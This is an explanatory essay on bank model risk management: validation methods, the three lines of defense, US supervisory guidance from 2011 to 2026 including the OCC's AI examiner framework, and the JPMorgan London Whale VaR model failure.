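Validators can test the parts of the model that produce more data. The bank can compare predicted and actual default rates each year across thousands of loans. For forecasts that take years to mature, the agencies suggested early-warning measures, such as whether new borrowers are missing more payments in their first months than earlier borrowers did at the same stage. They insisted that these measures complement a back-test over the full period rather than replace it.

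Unfortunately, the parts that are easy to test may not determine the extreme loss. In the simplest version of the Gaussian copula, with many small loans, the default rate in the worst year out of 1,000 is

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(d) + 3.09 × √ρ) / √(1 − ρ)]

where d is the average default rate, ρ is the correlation between borrowers' fortunes, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If d is 3%, the worst-year default rate is about 17% with a correlation of 0.10 and about 29% with a correlation of 0.20. Both versions predict the same average, and ten years of default rates would usually not settle which is right. The amount of capital therefore depends heavily on a number that the validator can't check well.

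She can still compare the estimate with other models, run the sensitivity test above, and check whether the bank would survive a specific disaster, such as a repeat of the worst recession on record. These checks provide weaker evidence than a back-test. The agencies accepted that, and told banks that couldn't use the usual tools to pay even more attention to the model's limitations and keep senior management fully informed of them. To report honestly on this model, she would give a range of estimates and explain which assumptions account for the range.

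For some models, nobody ever observes the outcome. A bank that screens for money laundering doesn't know how much laundering took place, so it can't count what its model missed. The OCC described a common alternative, in which reviewers examine the transactions the model flagged and a sample of those it didn't. The bank can use that sample to estimate how often the model misses laundering, but only laundering that a reviewer can recognize.

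### Models bought from vendors

Banks buy many of their models, and the vendor may refuse to reveal the code. The Federal Reserve and OCC applied the same principles to these models, with some changes to the process. They wanted banks to require evidence from the vendor about the model's design, intended use, test results and limitations. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model by checking that the vendor's data resembled its own customers or markets, justifying any customized settings, and comparing the model's outputs with the bank's own results.

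Without the code, the validator has to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks. Suppose the VaR model in the example is a vendor's product. She can enter the Treasury position alone, for which the VaR should be 2.33 × $10 million = $23.3 million. She can then enter equal and opposite positions in the same bond, for which the VaR should be zero. If the full portfolio gives $9.3 million and the product uses the simple formula, she can calculate the hidden correlation, 0.92, and ask the vendor where it came from.

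These tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. For example, if a fault appears only when interest rates are negative, a validator who doesn't test negative rates will miss it, though she might have noticed it in the code. Many vendors supply a certificate or validation report from another firm, but the OCC wrote that such reports "should not be taken at face value" and wanted managers to understand what the outside validator could not examine. The agencies also asked banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for the vendor going out of business or ending the contract.

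### What happens after a bad finding

Suppose the validator concludes that the correlation of 0.92 is unreliable and may be 0.82. The guidance called for rejecting the model if the bank couldn't fix the problem within the model's framework. Rejection is the safest way to deal with the model, but the desk still holds the bonds and needs to estimate their risk, so the bank must have a fallback.

The bank could instead adjust the output. Adding 25% raises the VaR to $11.6 million, which is enough if the correlation is 0.88 but not if it is 0.82. The bank could also use a stricter percentile, such as the loss that should be exceeded on only one day in 1,000 according to the model. That loss is $12.4 million, still below the correct 99% figure of $14.0 million. The agencies warned that an extreme point on a distribution may not be conservative if the distribution itself is wrong. They wanted banks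 to define and measure any conservatism they claimed. They also worried that banks would use a safety margin as an excuse not to improve the model, and that users would discount the outputs if the margin was excessive.

A tight limit on use can work better when nobody knows the size of the error. Halving both sides of the position keeps the correct VaR at or below $9.3 million even if the correlation falls to 0.68, but it also cuts the desk's expected profit by about half.

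Compensating controls reduce the harm from a flaw without fixing the flaw itself. The bank might run the benchmark model every day alongside the main one, review the correlation weekly, or hold extra capital in case the main model is wrong. These controls suit a temporary approval with a deadline. Without a deadline, the bank may get used to them and never repair the model.

Recalibrating or rebuilding the model is the lasting remedy, but it gives the desk another chance to push for assumptions that lower its risk numbers. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model, covered later, is a well-known case. The agencies therefore called for independent review of adjustments and validation of rebuilt models before use. They also recommended testing the old and new versions against the same actual results. If the new version doesn't perform better, it probably needs more changes before it replaces the old one.

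## The three lines of defense

If the validator restricts the trading desk's VaR model, someone has to make sure the desk obeys, and someone should check whether the validator looked hard enough for flaws. Many banks divide these duties among three groups, called the three lines of defense. The first line takes a risk, the second controls it, and the third, internal audit, checks the work of both.

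### One model and three groups

The trading desk is the first line of defense for its VaR model. It profits from the bond positions, so it is accountable for the model that measures their risk. It must also get the model validated. The desk is well placed to notice problems early. Arndorfer and Minto (2015) point out in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* that first-line staff deal with the bank's processes every day and know where controls may be weak.

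The second line is the risk department, which employs the validator. The department measures the desk's risk, sets limits and can restrict the model's use, but it doesn't take over the desk's responsibility. If the desk loses $14 million on a day when the model's VaR was $9.3 million, the head of the desk can't use the validator's approval as an excuse.

Internal auditors are the third line. They would check whether the validator finished on time, whether the bank entered her position limit in the trading system, and what happened when the desk exceeded it. They might also compare the bank's model inventory with the spreadsheets that traders use, and find an unreported second version of the model. They wouldn't normally re-estimate the correlation between corporate and Treasury bonds.

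Only the desk and the risk department are expected to look for errors in the VaR model itself, so it gets fewer checks than the name "three lines of defense" suggests. If the validator wrongly accepts a correlation of 0.92 but documents her reasoning well, the auditors will probably find a complete file and raise no objection.

### Ownership, controls and compliance

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC divided the work into ownership, controls and compliance, which is similar to the three lines of defense, though it never used that phrase. Ownership belonged to the business units. Controls included measuring and limiting risk, managing independent validation, and reporting problems to managers with a plan to correct them. Banks could assign these duties in several ways, as long as reporting lines and incentives were clear.

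Compliance matches the third line less neatly. The agencies considered model owners and control staff obliged to follow the bank's policies, and wanted specific processes to make sure they did. Internal auditors then verified that both groups had complied.

The agencies also wanted auditors to judge the validators' objectivity, competence and standing in the organization, which are roughly the conditions for effective challenge. Auditors weren't supposed to repeat the validators' work, but they were supposed to review an outside firm's validation as rigorously as an internal one and report their findings to the board or its delegate.

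Some auditors did validate models, and the agencies' rule was that those auditors should not help assess the overall framework. Suppose a small bank's only statistician works in internal audit. She may validate the bank's scorecard, but a colleague must then judge whether the bank manages model risk well, because that judgment partly concerns the quality of her validation. The colleague may lack the expertise to tell a good validation from a bad one. The rule also covered individuals rather than departments, so both auditors could still report to the same chief auditor, who may not welcome criticism of his own staff's work.

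The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes auditors as evaluators who generally don't duplicate validation, but it limits this description to "cases where internal audit is part of" a bank's model risk management. Its passage on internal audit omits the rule about auditors who perform validation.

### The formal versions

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) adopted the three lines in a position paper in January 2013. According to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, the paper named the first line as operational management, the second as risk management and compliance functions, and the third as internal audit. "Compliance" here means a department in the second line, whereas in the 2011 guidance it meant the duty to follow policy.

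In July 2020 the institute dropped "of Defense" from the name and called its revision the Three Lines Model. IIA (2020) explained that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The institute also accepted that the boundaries between the lines can be slightly blurred and that variations can work, which Zack noted with approval in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*. In September 2024 the IIA updated the paper again to match a new glossary.

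The OCC's Heightened Standards for large banks have more legal force than the institute's guidance, which is only advisory. They grew out of a 2010 program called "heightened expectations," which the OCC turned into formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC 2025). The OCC issued them under its statutory authority to set safety and soundness standards, and published them as Appendix D to part 30 of its regulations (12 CFR 30). KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* lists what they cover, including the roles of front line units, risk management and internal audit, and pay and performance programs. Boards must require an effective framework for governing risk, oversee management actively and exercise independent judgment.

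**The same division under four names**

| Line | In the VaR example | 2011 guidance | IIA, 2013 | Heightened Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trading desk | Ownership | Operational management | Front line units |
| Second | Validator and the rest of the risk department | Controls | Risk management and compliance functions | Risk management |
| Third | Internal auditors | Internal audit, which verifies compliance | Internal audit | Internal audit |

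The OCC wrote the Heightened Standards for banks with at least $50 billion in average total assets. On December 23, 2025, it proposed raising this threshold to $700 billion. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) reports that the change would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards* reports a drop from 31 organizations to five. The counts may differ because one parent company can own several covered banks. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank if it found the bank's operations highly complex or unusually risky.

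The OCC took comments until March 2, 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since adopted the change. Under the change, a typical national bank with $300 billion in assets would be free of the Heightened Standards as well as the 2011 guidance. The bank could keep all three lines but would have more freedom to merge or weaken them.

### Blurred duties and a false sense of security

The three lines were in use well before the institute's 2013 paper. By June of that year, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had already given two reasons for their failure in *Changing banking for good* (2013). Banks had blurred the lines, and front-line staff, who earned their pay by generating revenue, had much more status than the people in compliance, risk and audit. According to Rhizome (2019), the Commission also wrote of a "wholly misplaced sense of security."

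Blurring the lines of defense can do harm in two ways. The Commission thought that compliance staff who help develop a product may find it harder to act as an independent control later. Similarly, a validator who suggested the normal distribution to the VaR model's developers will be reluctant to criticize that choice. The Commission also worried that front-line staff would no longer feel responsible for risk. A trader who thinks checking the model is the validator's job may not mention that the hedge has stopped working.

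A false sense of security makes both problems worse. A board that believes three groups are controlling the desk's risk may let the desk double its positions. If those groups are doing little, the bank would have been safer with no second or third line and a more nervous board.

The Commission recommended keeping the three lines but separating them properly. It said a named non-executive director (a board member who doesn't help run the bank) should be personally responsible for protecting the independence of each control function, and that the bank should need the non-executive directors' agreement to dismiss its head of risk, compliance or internal audit. The Commission also approved of letting control staff contribute to the performance reviews of front-line staff, but warned against the reverse. These measures mostly protect department heads. A validator three levels below the head of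 risk would still depend on her own managers for support.

Defenders of the three lines largely blamed the banks. The UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors agreed that blurred accountability and poor controls had threatened the banks, and welcomed the report's support for internal audit as a central part of reform. In *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argued that the model's foundations are sound, but that banks adopt it half-heartedly, get poor results and then see their low opinion of it confirmed.

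This reply is consistent with the Commission's recommendations, but it is too convenient. The auditors' institute represents people who work in the third line, and Daisley and colleagues work for Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises banks. Blaming every failure on bad implementation also means that no failure can count as evidence against the model. If most banks struggle to implement the model after years of trying, that is a weakness of the model too.

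Banks do seem to struggle with the model. *The three lines of defence*, a Risk.net article, reports that they have had to revise it almost constantly. Some placed risk controllers inside the front line, which was expensive and left that line top-heavy. Many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, revised their frameworks. Changes across banks included adding intermediate lines or assigning staff by activity instead of department. A senior risk manager at a large US bank estimated that the work was about 80% done, up from 30% three or four years earlier. FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), from a standards body set up by the financial industry, calls the model a "force for good" but describes silos, duplicated work and disputes over who is accountable.

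The 2020 revision instead treats some blurring as acceptable. This seems right for sharing information but not for sharing authority. A validator can tell developers early which tests she will run and still be objective, but the head of trading shouldn't have a say in whether she approves the model.

### Shared responsibility and missing evidence

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) wrote in *Three Lines of Defence* that the three-lines model had spread across the financial sector in many countries although its origins were opaque and its effectiveness untested. They also reported an argument that spreading responsibility for risk among several groups reduces accountability and effectiveness.

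Suppose developers who know that nobody else will check their model find 80% of its flaws. The bank then appoints a validator who finds half of the flaws they miss. If the developers work as hard as before, the two find 90% together. But if the developers relax and find only 50%, the total falls to 75%, and the model is left with more flaws than it had without a validator. With these invented numbers, the validator helps only if the developers still find more than 60%.

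The Bank of England had addressed this problem several years earlier in *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, which quoted the Commission's remark that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned." The Bank accepted that large organizations need to delegate, but said that this must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people. Its solution was a regime that assigns a bank's key responsibilities to named senior individuals. Under such a regime, the head of trading might have to answer for the VaR model even if the validator had approved it, which would give him a reason to keep his developers working hard. This would help less if he couldn't tell whether they had tested the model carefully.

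Defenders have a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody has tested the model. FMSB's favorable verdict is the industry's judgment of its own practice, and Davies and Zhivitskaya note that there is little external validation of firms' controls. The Commission's evidence is also limited, because it studied banks that had gone wrong, and those cases can't show how many other failures the three lines prevented. Comparing banks with and without the model would be more informative, but so many have adopted it that researchers would struggle to find a good control group. The criticism therefore justifies low confidence in the three lines, but it doesn't show that they are ineffective.

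### A fourth line outside the bank

Arndorfer and Minto looked for the causes of past failures and found weaknesses in every line. Banks paid front-line staff mainly for meeting financial targets. Risk staff often officially reported to the board but dealt with senior managers day to day, and over time might adopt the views of the people they were supposed to control. Risk staff also had less experience and lower pay than front-line staff, and sometimes lacked the skill to challenge complex models. Internal auditors could misjudge which areas were risky and so audit the wrong ones.

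Well-known cases illustrate two of these points. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, held unauthorized positions for more than a year. Control staff repeatedly asked about irregularities in his trades, but nobody challenged his false answers forcefully enough. At UBS, internal auditors reviewed the desk that traded US mortgage derivatives and found weak controls, then took months to finalize their report.

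Arndorfer and Minto propose treating bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line of defense. Both would stay outside the bank but have a defined role in its system of controls, and they would share more information with internal auditors and each other. External auditors could assess the other three lines where this is relevant to the bank's accounts or regulatory compliance. The Federal Reserve had already moved in this direction in 2013, when it encouraged its examiners to rely on internal auditors' work and to supplement their own procedures by monitoring internal audit continuously.

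The proposal suits the UBS case best. A supervisor in regular contact with the auditors might have heard about the weak controls months before the final report. Such contact might not have helped at Société Générale, since Kerviel could have told an examiner the same lies. A fourth line also wouldn't raise validators' pay or give traders a reason to care about controls. For the traders, Arndorfer and Minto separately suggest making bonuses a small part of pay and giving them only to people who have first met a control objective.

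A defender of the three lines could reply that outsiders already had a role in the original model. Arndorfer and Minto describe external auditors and supervisors as complementing its three internal lines, so their proposal mostly adds coordination. The Commission had also written that every individual in a bank should be responsible for following the rules, and that banks shouldn't outsource this responsibility to a compliance department or the regulator, which is a reason not to count supervisors among a bank's own defenses. A trader who relies too much on the validator may come to rely on the examiner as well.

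Arndorfer and Minto also acknowledge that more disclosure can backfire if it changes people's behavior for the worse, and they want rules on who may see which documents. For example, if traders know that their conversations with internal auditors will reach the supervisor, they may stop volunteering problems, and the supervisor would then receive more reports with less information in them.

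## How supervisors enforced the guidance, and what replaced it in 2026

Examiners couldn't punish a bank merely for departing from the 2011 guidance, but bankers and their allies in Congress complained that examiners treated it as binding. This was possible because supervisors can pressure a bank long before a dispute reaches a court.

### From an examiner's question to a legal order

The Federal Reserve inspects banks on site and remotely, and keeps full-time examiners at the largest ones, according to *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Suppose one of these examiners asks for the bank's model inventory, picks the VaR model and finds that nobody has reviewed it since the trading desk doubled its positions. She may first raise this informally with the risk department.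 If she considers it serious, she can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written demand that the bank correct a deficiency.

An MRA isn't a legal order, but ignoring one can lead supervisors to give a bank's management a poor rating, and the bank may then struggle to get permission to buy a competitor. Supervisors keep MRAs confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out how often examiners criticized models or whether their demands were sensible.

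The largest banks faced further pressure from the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough capital left after a severe recession. Banks relied partly on their own models to show that they would. From 2011, the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan if it found the bank's methods weak, and so block a planned increase in dividends. It objected to Citigroup's plan in 2014 even though the bank's projected capital was above the minimum. The Federal Reserve began giving up this power in 2019.

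Enforcement orders are the strongest of these tools. They are legally binding and usually public, and supervisors can fine a bank that violates one. Supervisors can issue an order only for a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, but a bank that expects to lose a dispute over whether this standard is met, or wants to avoid one, will usually fix the model when the examiner first complains.

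### The GAO decision

In April 2019, Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had never submitted SR 11-7. On October 22, 2019, GAO decided that the guidance was a rule.

The act covers agency statements that have future effect and implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. GAO cited the Federal Reserve's statement that "all banks should ensure" that their internal policies were consistent with the guidance. The Federal Reserve replied that its supervisory letters are not binding. GAO said this didn't matter because the act's legislative history shows that Congress also meant to cover guidelines and general statements of policy.

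The act exempts agency procedures that don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO rejected this exemption because the guidance could lead banks to change how they manage models at the core of their business. It relied partly on a court case about an unpublished government paper that changed how officials valued natural gas products when calculating royalties. The comparison is a little strained, because that paper affected what companies owed, whereas SR 11-7 affected what examiners were likely to criticize. GAO also reasoned from the wording of the guidance and offered no evidence of how much banks had changed.

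GAO found that the Federal Reserve had skipped a step that applies even to non-binding documents. It didn't conclude that the guidance was binding. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress has treated the publication of such an opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule, which allows members to seek a vote on overturning it. Congress first overturned an agency action this way in 2018, but it didn't overturn SR 11-7, which stayed in force for six and a half years after GAO's decision.

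### Complaints of rigidity and cost

House Republicans used the same procedural argument in November 2025, when they asked the three agencies to withdraw the model guidance and other documents. According to FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Urge Rescission of Four Banking Guidance Documents*, they complained that the agencies had applied the model guidance far beyond its intended scope and held even "non-models" and low-risk processes to burdensome validation standards. They also said examiners treated the documents they wanted withdrawn as binding rules. Bank lawyers had made this broader complaint before. Hunton's *If It Walks Like a Duck: The Demise of the Guidance Masquerade* argued that the agencies were issuing regulations disguised as guidance, which avoided the public comment and cost-benefit analysis required for rules.

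The complaint about non-models is serious because reviewing them takes time away from testing more important models. Suppose a bank has 500 tools in its inventory, of which 300 do simple arithmetic or apply fixed rules. If each tool's annual review takes 30 hours, those 300 take 9,000 hours, about a year's work for five employees who could have been testing the VaR model. A bank that validates everything may therefore catch fewer important errors than one that ignores most of its spreadsheets.

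The OCC partly conceded the point about rigidity. In 2025 it told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC presented this as a correction of earlier misinterpretations and promised that examiners wouldn't criticize a bank solely for how often it validated if its approach suited its risks. The clarification suggests that some banks or examiners hadn't understood that the yearly review could simply affirm earlier work.

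Banks also complained about having too little guidance. In an October 2025 comment on AI regulation, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House science office that a lack of regulatory clarity was creating barriers. Shorter and looser guidance helps with the complaint about rigidity but may make the lack of clarity worse.

### The two texts compared

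When the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and all three agencies withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

**Main differences between the 2011 and 2026 guidance**

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | A "complex" quantitative method; simple arithmetic and rule-based software don't count |
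| Size of bank | All banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC; the FDIC exempted most banks below $1 billion | Mainly banks above $30 billion, plus smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Who validates | People with a degree of independence from development and use | No separate rule, but effective challenge needs "sufficient independence" |
| Frequency | A review at least once a year | Varies with the model and how often it changes |
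| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are lacking, with warnings and other controls | Possible if, for example, the business need is urgent, with warnings and other controls |
| Authority to restrict use | Control staff should have it | Critics need enough standing and influence to bring about changes |
| Departing from the guidance | Not a violation, but examiners could criticize weak practices and cite the guidance | No supervisory criticism, but unsafe practices can still lead to action |

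The new definition excludes many of the 300 simple tools in the example above. The VaR model fits in a spreadsheet too, but it relies on statistical theory, so it should still count. The desk could argue that it isn't "complex," a word the agencies added without saying how complex a model must be. Banks may also judge a model immaterial, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it, and then do little more than identify it and monitor whether it becomes material.

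The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, and the agencies listed damage to a bank's reputation among them. If a scorecard wrongly rejects good applicants, the bank now has to count the harm to them only to the extent that it has financial consequences.

The 2026 change to the guidance on using models before validation is smaller than it looks, because the 2011 guidance already allowed exceptions and the agencies still want banks to inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider limits on its use. But an urgent business need is harder for a validator to check than missing data, and a trading desk can nearly always claim one.

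### Rigor "rather than" structure

The agencies wrote in 2026 that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure." They also kept effective challenge, performed by experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity." A bank may therefore organize validation however it likes, as long as the people who do it are objective.

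This is close to the 2011 position that independence isn't an end in itself. However, in 2011 the agencies also gave advice on reporting lines, pay and the validator's stake in the outcome. In 2026 they mention reporting lines briefly, as an example of a possible conflict of interest between developers and validators. Their governance section doesn't mention the board of directors. They list limits on a model's use as a possible control but don't say who should have the authority to impose them.

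Suppose the head of trading hires the VaR model's validator, pays her out of the desk's profits and says that her work is rigorous. In 2015 an examiner could have criticized this arrangement before anything went wrong and cited the guidance for an example of a better one. The agencies have since dropped most of the advice that an examiner could check quickly, so an examiner today would have to show that the validator wasn't objective in practice. That requires reading her work closely and probably repeating some of it.

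The agencies can reply that the quick checks were misleading, since a separate department that never finds anything also passes them. That is a good reason not to rely on structure alone, but a weaker reason to play it down, because a validator's pay and reporting line are still some evidence of whether she will report bad news.

### What examiners can still do

The agencies state that non-compliance with the 2026 guidance will not result in supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still take supervisory action for violations of law or for unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. So an examiner who finds the neglected VaR model can still act, but she has to explain why the neglect endangers the bank.

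How often she can do this depends on what counts as unsafe. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed limiting the term, roughly, to practices that have caused or are likely to cause material financial harm. That standard would be hard to meet for models of rare events. If the correlation in the VaR model fails only in a crisis, the examiner may be unable to show that harm is likely until the crisis arrives.

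The new guidance is also part of a wider change in supervision. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC listed the guidance in a later proposal on enforcement, alongside the removal of reputation risk from examinations and a return to supervision "rooted in law."

### Reasons and objections

The Federal Reserve attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. The OCC said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examinations. These are reasonable goals, and a small bank with a few purchased models never needed the same arrangements as JPMorgan. But neither the Federal Reserve's cover letter nor the OCC's bulletin gives figures on what validation had cost or how many errors it had caught. The agencies had also relied on experience when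 they expanded the guidance in 2011.

One objection is that it is unclear who will check banks if supervisors do less. Three weeks before the agencies issued the new guidance, Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported risk managers' warnings that the US was replacing supervisors with internal auditors, and that this could compromise the auditors' independence. Auditors work for the bank and don't usually repeat the validator's tests. However, risk managers have an interest in strict supervision because it makes their own departments more important.

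Another objection is that the agencies left the hardest new problem, AI and especially agentic AI, to the banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes this complaint and cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Because the growth started from a low number, it is weak evidence of how much banks could lose, but the complaint doesn't depend on it.

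### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions with limited human direction. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," and told banks to let their own risk management and governance determine the controls. The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as machine learning used to build a credit scorecard. A chatbot that summarizes loan applications for a bank's officers is excluded, although a bad summary could affect a lending decision as much as a bad scorecard could.

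Excluding these systems left banks without joint model guidance for the technology they understood least, even though novelty is usually a reason for more checking. The case for excluding them is that the agencies wrote the guidance for methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a bank can't back-test generated text as it would a loss forecast. Detailed advice might also have been out of date within a year.

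The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in mid-May, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

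On November 4, 2026, the OCC on its own issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC took the phrase "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for what federal law calls artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary chatbots. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator.

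The OCC's framework (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance, by contrast, doesn't count rule-based software as a model. The OCC sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest as uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest as uses with significant autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances.

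The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars. The last pillar, assurance, concerns evidence that controls keep working and covers testing, documentation, vendors, and internal audit and independent challenge. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), testing can include trying to make the system misbehave and using one language model to grade another's answers. The law firm adds that highly autonomous, consequential or fast-changing uses may warrant more frequent or more substantive audit or independent challenge.

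A bank might use an AI agent to decide whether to release payments it has held on suspicion of fraud. In March, a validator tests the agent on 1,000 past cases and finds that it wrongly releases 2% of fraudulent payments. In May, the vendor updates the language model behind the agent, so the March result applies to a system the bank no longer uses. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognized that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when updates, new prompts or a vendor's modifications can change a system's behavior.

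The OCC treats independence as a matter of degree, writing that higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation." Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their work to a use's potential consequences, its rate of change and its reliance on outside models. This makes sense for a drafting assistant, which hardly needs a separate department to check it. But the factors can conflict. If the payments agent changes every week, the bank may want its developers to test it because they are faster, even though the potential losses justify using someone more independent. The framework doesn't assign fixed controls to any tier, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so examiners have to settle such cases by judgment.

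The OCC was more specific about employees who supervise AI systems. The National Law Review reports that, under the framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt a system's actions. Expertise and authority match the competence and influence that effective challenge requires. The framework usefully adds capacity. If one employee must approve each of the 2,000 decisions the payments agent makes in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds per decision and will probably approve nearly all of them, whatever her rank.

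A bank may buy software that runs on another company's AI model without having any contract with that company. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank is still accountable if the system fails. The bank can test the software on its own cases, but if neither supplier reveals much about the underlying model, the bank has to rely heavily on what the developer chose to test and report.

The framework has even less formal force than the old guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) says banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. A departure from it doesn't by itself justify an MRA, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). Still, examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, and Greenberg Traurig advises banks to consider paying close attention to it when they design their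 own controls. Law firms earn money from such advice, but they are probably right that banks will want to know what their examiners read, which is also how the 2011 guidance gained much of its influence.

### The UK, Canada and the euro area

Supervisors elsewhere still demand independence more explicitly. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. One of its five principles calls for independent validation, and whoever approves a model is supposed to make sure the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. The bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The same principles apply to AI models.

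Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. OSFI expects the people who review a model to be independent of those who develop it, and the guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers insurers as well as banks.

The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers only the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements, but it is the most specific about structure. Large banks should put validators and developers in separate units, while some smaller banks may keep them in the same unit if different people do the two jobs. A US bank with a large subsidiary in the euro area may therefore need separate validators there, and could find it simpler to keep them separate in the US too. A 2025 revision added a section on machine learning, under which banks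 should justify a model's complexity and be able to explain its results.

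## Two banks where model checks failed

JPMorgan Chase had a separate group that reviewed models before use, but that group approved a faulty VaR model less than ten months after the 2011 guidance was issued. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, risk measures had shown warning signs for years, and managers changed the assumptions behind them in 2022.

### A new VaR model at JPMorgan

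JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Its London office also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge against a credit crisis. Bruno Iksil, a trader there, took positions so large that people in the market called him the London Whale.

The office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row in January 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, an academic case study. Its positions also pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million after staff told him that a new model would soon lower the office's figure.

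JPMorgan Chase had published its own task force's report on the losses in January 2013. According to the task force, an investment office employee who had never developed a VaR model built the new one, and he didn't get the extra support he asked for. He reported to a trader, who told him shortly before the approval to "keep the pressure on" the model reviewers. The reviewers let the office start using the model on January 30, 2012, and the Senate subcommittee found that the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

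The trading desk had just exceeded its risk limit, so it had much to gain from a new model that halved its measured risk. The reviewers knew that the traders wanted the model, which was a reason to test it harder than usual. The traders may also have had legitimate reasons for wanting it. People in the office believed that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and new international capital rules gave the bank another reason to update it.

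### What the reviewers checked and left open

JPMorgan's Model Review Group back-tested the model on only some trading days in a two-month period. The developer said the office lacked the data for a longer test, and the task force found that neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers objected.

The reviewers did notice that employees calculated VaR by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, and considered this error-prone. They approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. They had no good reason to think the office could do this in time, and nobody checked whether it had.

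*Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) describes a formula error in one of the spreadsheets that lowered the reported VaR. The formula was supposed to divide the change in an estimated default rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the result should have been about 9.5% (0.2 divided by 2.1), but the spreadsheet gave about 4.8% (0.2 divided by 4.2). Dividing by the sum always halves the result, so the task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility used to calculate VaR. It couldn't say exactly how much this had lowered VaR, partly because the error may not have affected every instrument.

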